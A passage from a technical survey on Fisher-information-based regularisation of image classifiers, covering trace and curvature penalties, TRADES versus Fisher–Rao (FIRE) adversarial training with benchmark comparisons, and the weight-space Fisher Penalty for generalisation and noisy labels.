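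DiGN helps less with other kinds of corruption. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts was 86.3 per cent, against 77.7 for ordinary training and 89.3 for AugMix. Combining DiGN with AugMix gave 90.7. On larger photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, average accuracy over all corruptions rose only from 42.8 to 43.7 per cent, and the noise had to be restricted to a fifth of the pixels to keep accuracy on clean images high.

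The DiGN paper does not report robust accuracy under attack. It mentions preliminary signs of some robustness to l2 attacks and leaves stronger attacks as an open question. The results support a trace penalty as protection against random noise, the case the derivation covers.

### The trace penalty under attack

In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) attacked a network trained with a penalty on the input Fisher trace. They were studying why large adversarial changes to a robust classifier's input tend to look like the target class to a person, and they compared several defences as part of that work.

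Their penalty starts from the same identity as that of Shen and colleagues, G = (BJ)ᵀ G_out (BJ), but keeps all three factors. If v is a random vector with K independent entries of mean zero and variance one, the squared length of (BJ)ᵀ G_out^½ v is an unbiased estimate of tr(G). Each v requires one backward pass through the network, whatever the number of classes.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 15 epochs with the loss L + (ε²/2) tr(G), where ε = 8/255, and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and up to ten restarts. Its robust accuracy was higher than that of undefended networks, which dropped quickly to zero, but lower than that of adversarially trained ones. A network trained with a penalty on the loss gradient had similar robust accuracy. The two penalised networks also had the lowest clean accuracy in the comparison, so adversarial training gave better clean and robust accuracy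 than either penalty.

This is direct evidence that a trace penalty gives some protection against attacks, though it comes from a single penalty weight and a short training run. Two of the theoretical claims behind the penalty don't hold. Helland and VanHoudnos treat ½ε² tr(G) as an upper limit, to second order, on how far an l∞ attacker can move the prediction. The limit is valid for an l2 attacker, but changing every pixel value by ε gives a change with l2 length ε√d, so the l∞ limit needs an extra factor of d, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Raising the penalty weight is not an easy remedy, because clean accuracy had already fallen.

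They also claim that a small penalty forces the logits to vary slowly with the input. This can fail when the softmax saturates. In the logistic classifier with its logits multiplied by five, the trace at the image is 0.007 although the logit difference has a slope of 20. Their proof uses the fact that softmax never amplifies a change in the logits. This shows that the probabilities vary slowly if the logits do, but the claim requires the converse.

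### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, arrived at a related penalty by examining networks that were already robust. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, trained it a little further on adversarial examples, and found from the eigenvalues of the Hessian H before and after that the curvature had dropped sharply.

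The change also showed in the networks' accuracy under attacks with a limit of 4/255. Before the extra training, accuracy was 38.0 per cent under FGSM and 0.2 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0 and 56.9 per cent. FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear loss, so an attacker gains less from taking many steps as the loss surface gets flatter.

To see whether low curvature could itself produce robustness, they worked out the case of two classes and a quadratic loss. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the classifier errs, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H. A change of length r raises the loss by at most ‖∇L‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the least distance at which an adversarial example can lie:

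r ≥ (‖∇L‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖∇L‖²) − 1)

With a gradient norm of 1 and c = 1, the distance is at least 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. An upper bound of the same form replaces ‖∇L‖ with the component of the gradient along the top eigenvector, so the formula is exact when the gradient and that eigenvector point in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two was 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after the adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

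Their method, CURE, aims to reduce the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. For a random Gaussian vector z, that sum is the average of ‖Hz‖², and the difference between two gradients approximates Hz:

Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)]/h

Random directions would need many samples, because only a few eigenvalues are large. Since the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature, CURE uses a single z, the sign of the gradient rescaled to length 1, and adds the penalty

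γ ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The step length was h = 1.5. The paper states that pixel values ran from 0 to 255, so this step would change each value by about 0.03 of a grey level. If they ran from 0 to 1 during training, the change would be about 7 levels, close to the attack limit of 8. The 0-to-1 range fits better with the paper's argument that a finite step captures bending that the Hessian at one point misses, such as at the kinks of a ReLU network.

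CURE penalises squared eigenvalues, so it puts more weight on the largest ones than a Fisher trace does. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same trace as one with 1, 1, 1 and 1, but its squared eigenvalues add up to 16 instead of 4. CURE also uses the true label, whereas G averages over all labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Finally, CURE does not penalise the gradient, so a loss that rises steeply in a straight line incurs no penalty. The trace of G would penalise this steepness, except where the softmax has saturated.

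The finite step discourages saturation. In the logistic example, a step of 1.5 along the gradient goes well past the boundary, which is 0.55 away. Multiplying the logits by five raises the penalty, before multiplication by γ, from about 12 to about 400, even though the trace of G falls from 1.44 to 0.007.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained existing networks for 20 more epochs with CURE and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

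| CIFAR-10 | Clean: ResNet-18 | Clean: WideResNet-28×10 | Robust: ResNet-18 | Robust: WideResNet-28×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE provides most of the robustness of adversarial training and needs two backward passes per update instead of roughly ten. But it lowers clean accuracy by more than 11 points on both networks, and on the larger network adversarial training is better in both clean accuracy and robustness. Results were similar on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 12/255 was 28.4 per cent with CURE and 0.9 per cent with ordinary training. Another group reported 33 per cent for adversarial training on SVHN.

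Further tests supported CURE's robustness. The WideResNet's robust accuracy was 41.1 per cent under PGD with 40 or 100 steps, and 44.5 per cent under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. If the network had only been masking its gradients, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. AutoAttack later lowered it to 38.5 per cent on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. This drop of about three points means that the original evaluation was slightly optimistic, but most of the robustness was real.

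Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks robust by reducing curvature. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't completely isolate the effect of curvature. The sign of the gradient is also the direction of an FGSM attack, so CURE evaluates a gradient at a point that is nearly an adversarial example, at least if h corresponds to 7 grey levels. They partly address this by arguing that CURE never minimises the loss at that point, and that adversarial training on FGSM examples had failed to make networks robust in earlier work.

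### Smooth and confident predictions

CURE and DiGN rely on labelled images. Wang (2018), in *Adversarial confidence and smoothness regularizations for scalable unsupervised discriminative learning*, used related ideas to sort images into classes without labels. Wang calls tr(G) the "Fisher criterion for local stability", but uses it only to inspect trained networks. The smoothness penalty is instead the largest change in the prediction within a small l2 radius, measured by the squared Hellinger distance, which for small steps is about a quarter of the KL divergence.

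Smoothness alone would allow the network to give every image the same prediction, so Wang adds a term that rewards confidence. For each class, suppose we pick an image from the batch with probability proportional to the network's predicted probability for that class, then draw a label from the network's prediction for that image. The term measures how often the label differs from the class we started with, using the class where this happens most. It is zero only if every prediction is fully confident and every class has at least one image.

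On MNIST, a network trained this way assigned 98.78 per cent of test digits to the right group, while the same network trained with labels scored 99.46 per cent. The unsupervised network had a lower average trace than the supervised one for every digit. A third network, trained on only 100 labelled digits, was also smooth, but it misclassified 11 per cent of the test set and its predictions were not confident. A small trace alone is therefore weak evidence of a classifier's quality.

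Wang argues, without running any attacks, that a smooth network with fully confident predictions would be hard to attack because all its gradients would be zero. But gradient masking also produces zero gradients at the image. Real protection requires the prediction to stay constant over a whole region, and the region in this experiment was tiny. Its radius was 0.1 on standardised pixel values, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the CW attack typically needed a perturbation of length about 1.07 to fool the undefended MNIST network of Shen and colleagues.

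### The robust information bottleneck

All these penalties apply to the final prediction or its loss. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, moved the Fisher penalty to an earlier stage. Their network computes a random feature T from the input X, and a classifier then predicts the label Y from T alone. The feature minimises

−I(T;Y) + γ I(T;X) + β Φ(T|X)

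where I is mutual information. The first two terms are the ordinary information bottleneck. The third, Φ(T|X), is the trace of the Fisher information that T carries about the input, averaged over inputs. If T is simply a class drawn with the softmax probabilities, Φ is the average trace of G.

Any classifier that uses only the features T has a Fisher trace no larger than that of T, so limiting the trace of T also limits it for every such classifier.

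Whether saturation can lower the penalty depends on the choice of feature. It can for a two-valued feature with a logistic probability, where Φ is ‖w‖² p(1 − p), as for the logistic classifier. Pensia and colleagues note that this penalty favours confident predictions as well as small weights. For a feature T = Ax + noise, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance 1, Φ is the sum of the squared entries of A, whatever the input. The only way to lower this penalty is to make the feature respond less to the input relative to the noise. If a deep network h(x) replaces Ax, Φ becomes the sum of the squared derivatives of h, which is a pure Jacobian penalty.

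They solve a Gaussian version of the problem exactly, using squared prediction error in place of −I(T;Y) and dropping the I(T;X) term. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each relevant direction in input space has a strength λᵢ, its squared covariance with the target. The best feature drops every direction with λᵢ below β and keeps the others with a squared weight proportional to √(λᵢ/β) − 1. Increasing the penalty strength β discards the least predictive directions first, as one would hope for a robust feature.

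They also derive a guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over random draws of T. Let the margin be the probability of the winning class minus that of the runner-up. A change of length ε moves the distribution of T by a KL divergence of at most about ½ε²Φ(T|X = x). Pensia and colleagues state this as an equality for every direction, but it is an upper bound: a change perpendicular to w has no effect in the logistic case. A standard inequality then limits the loss of margin to ε√Φ(T|X = x). Averaging over inputs gives

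P(no change of length ε flips the answer) ≥ P(margin > √η) − ε²Φ(T|X)/η

apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than ε². With ε = 0.5, η = 0.25 and an average Φ of 0.1, a classifier with margins above 0.5 on 90 per cent of inputs would be safe on at least 80 per cent.

Saturation matters again because of the remainder. For the logistic classifier with logits multiplied by five, the margin is almost 1 and Φ is 0.007, so the bound without its remainder would imply near-complete safety at ε = 0.6, even though the boundary is only 0.55 away. The guarantee is sound for small enough ε, but we can't tell from Φ alone how small ε must be. A feature produced by a linear map with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise avoids this problem because its Fisher information is the same everywhere.

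Pensia and colleagues report that their features made classifiers more robust on synthetic and real data. *ITSA* (2022) later applied the idea to stereo matching, in which a network estimates depth from a pair of images. The aim was to discourage shortcuts, which are cues that work in the training data but fail elsewhere. Networks with the Fisher term did better on unfamiliar data than those with the ordinary bottleneck, but the term was hard to compute, so *ITSA* replaced it with a substitute that takes less computation.

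## Fisher–Rao distance and KL divergence in adversarial training

Random noise mostly moves an image in directions that hardly affect the prediction. Adversarial training instead uses the most harmful allowed change to each training image, so its objective puts a maximisation inside a minimisation. The network's weights should make the following loss small on average:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x+δ)

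Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with several steps of PGD. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, which typically makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, ε is the only setting for trading clean accuracy against robustness.

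### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced such a setting. They start by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. Either the network already misclassifies the unaltered image, or it classifies the image correctly but some allowed change crosses a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind:

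−log p_y(x) + λ max KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ))

Here λ is a weight, not an eigenvalue (the original paper writes it as 1/λ), and the maximum is over all allowed δ. The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image. The second compares two predictions and doesn't depend on the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The mixed-label identity of Damodaran and colleagues doesn't apply because the perturbed prediction is the second argument of the divergence.

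Zhang, Xing and colleagues base TRADES on an upper bound on the robust error, which they prove for two classes. They call the extension to more classes a heuristic. They also write the second term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. That entropy doesn't depend on δ, so the attack is the same with either term, but minimising the cross-entropy would also reward confidence on the clean image. Later papers generally state TRADES with the KL divergence.

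On CIFAR-10, a large network (WideResNet-34-10) trained with λ = 6 reached 84.9 per cent clean accuracy and 56.6 per cent robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3 and 47.0 per cent. An older method in the same comparison, which used random Gaussian noise instead of an attack, scored 94.6 per cent on clean images but only 0.15 per cent under PGD. This suggests that noise-consistency training alone offers little protection against an attacker.

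### Small and large perturbations

For small changes of l2 length up to ε, TRADES penalises the largest eigenvalue of G, since its second term is then about

½λε² λ_max(G)

This is the penalty that Shen and colleagues originally planned. The inner search is also closely related to the spectral attack. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so TRADES starts from a tiny random change, where the gradient is about Gδ. Zhao and colleagues find the top eigenvector by repeatedly replacing δ with Gδ, rescaled to a fixed length.

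With an l∞ limit of ε, the largest eigenvalue of G gives only an upper bound on the maximum of ½δᵀGδ. No allowed change has Euclidean length greater than ε√d, so the maximum is at most ½dε² λ_max(G). It is at least ½ε² tr(G), which is the average of ½δᵀGδ over all ways of changing each pixel value by +ε or −ε.

The expansion breaks down for changes large enough to flip a confident prediction. In a classifier with two classes and linear logits, the attacker must change the logit difference by log(p/(1−p)) to reach a tie. The slope then cancels out, and both the estimated and the exact divergence depend only on the starting probability:

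| Probability before the attack | Estimated KL at a tie | Exact KL at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.024 | 0.69 |

Attacks of size 8/255 change nearly all of an ordinary network's predictions, and they changed the predictions of the TRADES network above on 28 per cent of all test images. The expansion is therefore unreliable for many of the images that matter most.

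The tiny errors Zhang and colleagues measured at this limit probably don't reflect worst-case changes. PGD fooled the same four networks on more than half of the images, and in the linear case, flipping even a prediction of 0.9 produces an error of 0.15.

### The Fisher–Rao distance

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, kept the structure of TRADES but replaced the KL divergence with the squared Fisher–Rao distance D. They call the method FIRE:

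−log p_y(x) + λ max D(p(x), p(x+δ))²

The distance has a simple formula, because length has its ordinary meaning in the coordinates 2√pₖ, where the Fisher information is the identity matrix. The squares of these coordinates add up to 4, which places every prediction on a sphere of radius 2. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc, whose length is the radius times the angle:

D(p, q) = 2 arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

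With two classes, and logit differences h and h′ for the two inputs, the same distance is

D = 2 |arctan(exp(h′/2)) − arctan(exp(h/2))|

The coordinates are nonnegative, so the angle is at most a right angle and the Fisher–Rao distance is at most π. The distance reaches π when no class has positive probability under both predictions. The KL divergence grows without limit as q's probability for a class that is likely under p approaches zero.

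Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 before a change and 0.6 after it. Then

√(0.9 × 0.6) + √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.735 + 0.2 = 0.935

and D = 2 arccos 0.935, or about 0.73. Half its square is 0.26. The KL divergence is 0.23 from the first prediction to the second and 0.31 in the other direction, whereas the Fisher–Rao distance is the same both ways.

For two nearby predictions, KL ≈ ½D², so FIRE and TRADES penalise the same quantity up to a constant. The squared Hellinger distance is another function of D:

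H² = 2(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)) = 2(1 − cos(D/2))

The squared Hellinger distance H² never exceeds the KL divergence, and for nearby predictions it is about half as large. Wang's version has an extra factor of ½, which is why the ratio given earlier was a quarter. In the example, H² is 0.13.

Picot and colleagues define the distance by paths through the space of images, with G measuring their length. But their formula allows paths through any predictions, including ones the network may never produce, so with more than two classes it can give a shorter distance than the definition does. However, FIRE needs only the two predictions, whereas De and Säfken had to follow a path step by step.

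### How the two penalties act in training

For the logistic classifier with slope 4 and probability 0.9, the attack can reach the boundary, which is 0.55 away, because the allowed l2 change in the table is 0.6.

| Logits multiplied by | ½ε² λ_max(G) | Worst-case KL | Worst-case ½D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.32 | 2.10 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 20.3 | 4.93 |

When the softmax saturates, the Fisher information eigenvalue is small even if an attack can change the prediction. The two penalties computed on an actual attack, the KL divergence and half the squared Fisher–Rao distance (½D²), are still large in that case. The KL divergence keeps growing with the logits, while ½D² levels off at π²/2, or about 4.93.

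This limit changes which images influence training most. Suppose the network is certain of the correct class on the clean image, and let p′ be that class's probability on the attacked image. The derivative with respect to the logit difference on the attacked image has size 1 − p′ for the KL divergence and D√(p′(1−p′)) for ½D².

| p′ | Push from KL | Push from ½D² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
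| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The KL divergence has its strongest effect on attacked images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, whereas the Fisher–Rao penalty has its strongest effect on attacked images nearer the decision boundary and very little on the most confident failures. This could help clean accuracy if the network can't become robust on those failures without damaging its other predictions, but it could also leave some of the worst failures uncorrected. Picot and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation of FIRE's behaviour to future work.

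FIRE also uses a larger weight than TRADES. For small changes, its λ = 12 on D² is equivalent to a weight of 24 on the KL divergence, four times the usual TRADES weight of 6. Picot and colleagues chose 12 because it gave about the same clean accuracy as TRADES on CIFAR-10, so their experiments compare two penalties that differ in strength as well as in shape.

### FIRE's benchmark results

They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on MNIST and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacks were limited to l∞ changes of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets. A further CIFAR-10 comparison used WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 extra images. This comparison includes MART, a method related to TRADES that treats misclassified images differently, and RST, whose training schedule for the extra data FIRE adopted. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, with robust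 accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain adversarial | 98.53 ± 0.06% | 88.62 ± 0.23% | 2h03 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.27 ± 0.03% | 94.27 ± 0.18% | 2h22 |
| MNIST | FIRE | 99.22 ± 0.02% | 94.44 ± 0.14% | 2h06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial | 87.56 ± 0.09% | 44.07 ± 0.27% | 10h51 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, FIRE's settings | 85.84 ± 0.31% | 50.47 ± 0.36% | 13h49 |
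| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, its own settings | 84.79 ± 0.24% | 52.12 ± 0.28% | 17h49 |
| CIFAR-10 | FIRE | 85.98 ± 0.09% | 51.45 ± 0.32% | 11h00 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, FIRE's settings | 59.62 ± 0.42% | 25.89 ± 0.26% | 13h49 |
| CIFAR-100 | FIRE | 61.03 ± 0.21% | 26.42 ± 0.21% | 11h10 |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | MART | 87.39 ± 0.12% | 56.69 ± 0.28% | 13h53 |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | RST | 89.49 ± 0.41% | 59.69 ± 0.26% | 22h12 |
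| CIFAR-10, extra data | FIRE | 89.73 ± 0.04% | 59.97 ± 0.11% | 18h30 |

FIRE and TRADES are both far more robust than plain adversarial training. Only the comparison between the two isolates the choice of distance, and their results differ by about one point or less, except that FIRE's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 1.4 points higher.

FIRE's lead over MART is larger, at 2.3 points in clean accuracy and 3.3 in robust accuracy. But FIRE beats RST by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so most of its lead over MART probably comes from the training schedule.

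### Are the gains larger than the noise?

With five runs of each method, the standard error of a difference between two means is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For TRADES and FIRE under the same settings, this gives:

| Data | Clean gain of FIRE | Standard error | Robust gain of FIRE | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
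| CIFAR-100 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. The gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is even clearer. On MNIST, the gain in robust accuracy could easily be noise.

These standard errors do not include the uncertainty from the choice of test images. An accuracy near 50 per cent on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points from this source. Much of this error should cancel in the comparison because both methods are tested on the same images, but what remains makes a one-point gain somewhat less certain.

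The choice of settings matters more than the choice of distance. With its own settings, TRADES beats FIRE on CIFAR-10 by 0.67 points in robust accuracy but trails it by 1.19 points in clean accuracy. Changing λ can produce a similar trade-off without changing the distance. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised the TRADES weight from 3 to 4 on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell by 0.92 points and robust accuracy under PGD rose by 0.58 points.

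Picot and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both methods over many values of λ, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging two runs for each value. Where clean accuracy was below 80 per cent, the methods performed about equally. Above that level, FIRE's clean accuracy was up to one point higher at the same robust accuracy. The KL divergence reached the highest robust accuracy, 44.2 per cent against 43.6 for FIRE, but with 2.5 points less clean accuracy. These results suggest that FIRE has a small advantage when clean accuracy is a priority, although two runs per setting are few.

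The advantage nearly disappears when both methods use a better training recipe. Self-adaptive training, which softens the labels using the network's own earlier predictions, reached 83.39 per cent clean and 53.11 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding FIRE raised these to 83.70 and 53.26 per cent, gains of less than two standard errors.

FIRE also had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the squared Hellinger distance, at 51.45 per cent against 50.52. Since H² rises whenever D does, the same change to an image maximizes both, but the training gradients differ. For small changes H² is a quarter of D², so the Hellinger penalty is also much weaker at equal λ, and the result may reflect that difference.

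The claimed 20 per cent saving in training time matches the CIFAR-10 results, where FIRE took 11h00 and TRADES took 13h49. On MNIST the saving is 11 per cent. Picot and colleagues suggest that FIRE is faster because its loss takes five operations and the KL divergence six. This is implausible because the loss is a short calculation on ten numbers per image, while every attack step runs the whole network forwards and backwards. Plain adversarial training took 10h51, almost the same as FIRE, so the extra time for TRADES probably comes from its code.

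### Unstable TRADES runs

The small standard deviations above don't hold for every choice of settings. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One had a robust accuracy of 24.4 per cent under PGD and 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack. The other scored higher under PGD, at 28.7 per cent, but only 10.4 per cent under AutoAttack. Much of that drop came from the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, which is a sign of gradient masking.

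In their account, the network overfits to the perturbations that the inner attack finds. It learns to make the divergence hard for a gradient-based attack to increase, without making its predictions stable. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which should never happen if the attack works. Some runs later recovered on their own.

The instability depends strongly on the training settings. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of ten runs were unstable at a TRADES weight of 3, but none were at a weight of 6. Picot and colleagues trained TRADES with that batch size and learning rate and a weight of 6, so instability probably doesn't explain FIRE's advantage. The same mechanism could affect FIRE, whose attack also maximizes the distance that training minimizes. However, the AutoAttack results make severe masking unlikely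 in the networks that Picot and colleagues tested.

### More recent alternatives

In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revive the use of the top eigenvector of G to generate training examples. They compute it from a K × K matrix, change every pixel value by 8/255 according to the sign of its entry in the eigenvector, and train on the clean and altered images with ordinary cross-entropy. Their second method uses an iterative attack that maximises the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

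| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, l2 limit 0.5 | Median λ_max(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| Cross-entropy plus KL attack | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| Top eigenvector | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

Both new methods beat TRADES by more than five points, a much larger margin than FIRE's. However, Wei and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. They also trained with an l∞ limit but ran AutoAttack with an l2 limit, so their figures aren't comparable with FIRE's. The eigenvector result is also surprising for a single step computed at the clean image. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, the published algorithm doesn't check which sign of the eigenvector raises the loss, so some of its training examples may be easier to classify than the originals.

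Again, the eigenvalues do not track robustness. TRADES has twice the median eigenvalue of PGD training but higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The eigenvector method's median eigenvalue is a quarter of the combined attack's, but the two are almost equally robust.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the KL divergence to compare two distributions over images, one giving more weight to images close to the original and the other to images that fool the classifier. Training increases the divergence between them so that fewer nearby images are adversarial, and the resulting objective is a rescaled form of adversarial training. The aim is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random change to an image leaves the classifier's answer the same, which is a weaker requirement than resisting the worst change.

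*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) uses the Fisher–Rao norm rather than the Fisher–Rao distance used in FIRE. The norm measures the size of the network's weights using their Fisher information. The paper derives a penalty on the logits from this norm and reports that adding this penalty improves PGD training, TRADES and MART.

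## Fisher information of the weights

The Fisher–Rao norm is built from the weight Fisher information F, which measures how fast the predictions change when the weights move and the images stay fixed. Let g(x, y) be the gradient of −log p_y with respect to the weights for an image x. Then

F = E[g(x, ŷ) g(x, ŷ)ᵀ]

where the average runs over the training images and over labels ŷ drawn from the model's own prediction for each image. The trace of F is the average squared length of g.

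F also approximates the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights, just as G approximates the Hessian with respect to the input. Where this curvature is small, the loss surface is called flat, and many researchers think that flat solutions tend to generalise better, meaning that they do better on new images. Adversarial robustness is a separate matter. Take a logistic classifier with logit difference wx + b, whose weights are w and b. The trace of F is

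p(1−p)(x² + 1)

which contains the slope w only through p. At x = 1, the two classifiers compared earlier, with slopes of 4 and 400 and p = 0.9, therefore both have a trace of 0.18, although the decision boundary is a hundred times closer in the steep one.

Many papers use the "empirical Fisher" instead, which replaces the sampled label ŷ with the training label y. In the same classifier its trace is (1−p_y)²(x² + 1), which is 0.02 when the classifier gives the training label a probability of 0.9 and 1.62 when it gives that label a probability of 0.1. F, which does not use the training labels, has a trace of 0.18 in both cases. The empirical trace is therefore large on images that the network has not fitted, including mislabelled ones.

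### The Fisher Penalty

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) studied why networks trained with a small learning rate often generalise badly. They trained a Wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet at learning rates of 0.0316 and 0.001. At the smaller rate, the trace of F rose sharply early in training, and the network overfitted severely. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the trace in the first two to seven epochs predicted final test accuracy across learning rates. They concluded that a large learning rate implicitly keeps the trace small.

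To test this, they penalised the trace directly. For a batch of B images, the Fisher Penalty draws one label ŷᵢ per image from the model's prediction and adds

μ ‖(1/B) Σᵢ g(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)‖²

to the loss. They recompute the penalty's gradient only every ten steps to save time. They justify using one averaged gradient by its strong observed correlation with the trace, but there is also an exact reason. With labels drawn from the model, g has mean zero for every image, so the products between different images average out. The expected value of the squared length is the batch's trace divided by B.

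Sampling the labels also changes what the penalty does. Ordinary backpropagation treats the drawn labels as fixed, so it ignores how changing p changes the frequency of each label. In the logistic classifier with p = 0.9, the likely label pushes p up weakly and the unlikely label pushes it down strongly, and the two pushes cancel exactly on average. The same happens in any model whose logits are linear in the weights. With ordinary backpropagation, the penalty therefore does not reward saturation as directly as the formula for F suggests. Its average effect comes entirely from the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, which are zero in a linear model but not in a deep network.

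The table shows test accuracy in two experiments. In the first, the small learning rate was 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, and the CIFAR networks trained without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images). In the second, all networks used the best learning rate and augmentation.

| Network and data | Best rate | Small rate with penalty | Best rate, augmented | The same with penalty |
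|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.67% | 56.73% | 54.70% | 60.00% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09% | 66.41% | 74.41% | 74.19% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 49.87% | 59.82% | 65.08% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96% | 57.05% | 69.48% | 71.53% |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 79.66% | 87.16% | 87.52% |

Without the penalty, networks scored up to 9 points lower at the small learning rate than at the best rate. Adding the penalty at the small rate let every network at least match its score at the best rate. The gains in the second experiment were about 5 points for two networks and much smaller or absent for the others.

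Jastrzębski and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. At the small learning rate, this was generally worse than the Fisher Penalty, reaching 75.68 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 79.66, but it gave the best result for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, at 58.68 per cent. The Fisher Penalty draws its labels from the model, but drawing them uniformly at random worked about as well. Early in training, when the Fisher Penalty matters most, the model's predictions are close to uniform, so the two penalties nearly coincide. Networks that received the Fisher Penalty only from a later epoch had clearly lower test accuracy.

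### Memorising wrong labels

Part of the benefit seems to come from slower memorisation. When the model's prediction is nearly uniform, a random training label resembles one drawn from that prediction, so the squared gradient on a mislabelled image is close to the trace of F. Penalising the trace should then slow the learning of mislabelled images more than that of correctly labelled ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by replacing a quarter or half of the training labels with random ones. They compared the penalty with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

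| Random labels | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Fisher Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | VGG-11 | 41.74% | 52.31% | 60.18% |
| 25% | ResNet-52 | 53.30% | 61.61% | 58.31% |
| 50% | VGG-11 | 30.05% | 39.15% | 51.33% |
| 50% | ResNet-52 | 43.35% | 51.71% | 47.99% |

The penalty helped both networks, by as much as 21 points, but mixup was better on the ResNet. Training curves supported the explanation, because penalised networks had memorised fewer of the wrong labels at the same accuracy on correctly labelled training images. The penalty also slows learning on correct labels, so it can cause underfitting at very small learning rates. Label smoothing can also help with wrong labels, but it works by lowering the target for every image.

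### The determinant as a measure of flatness

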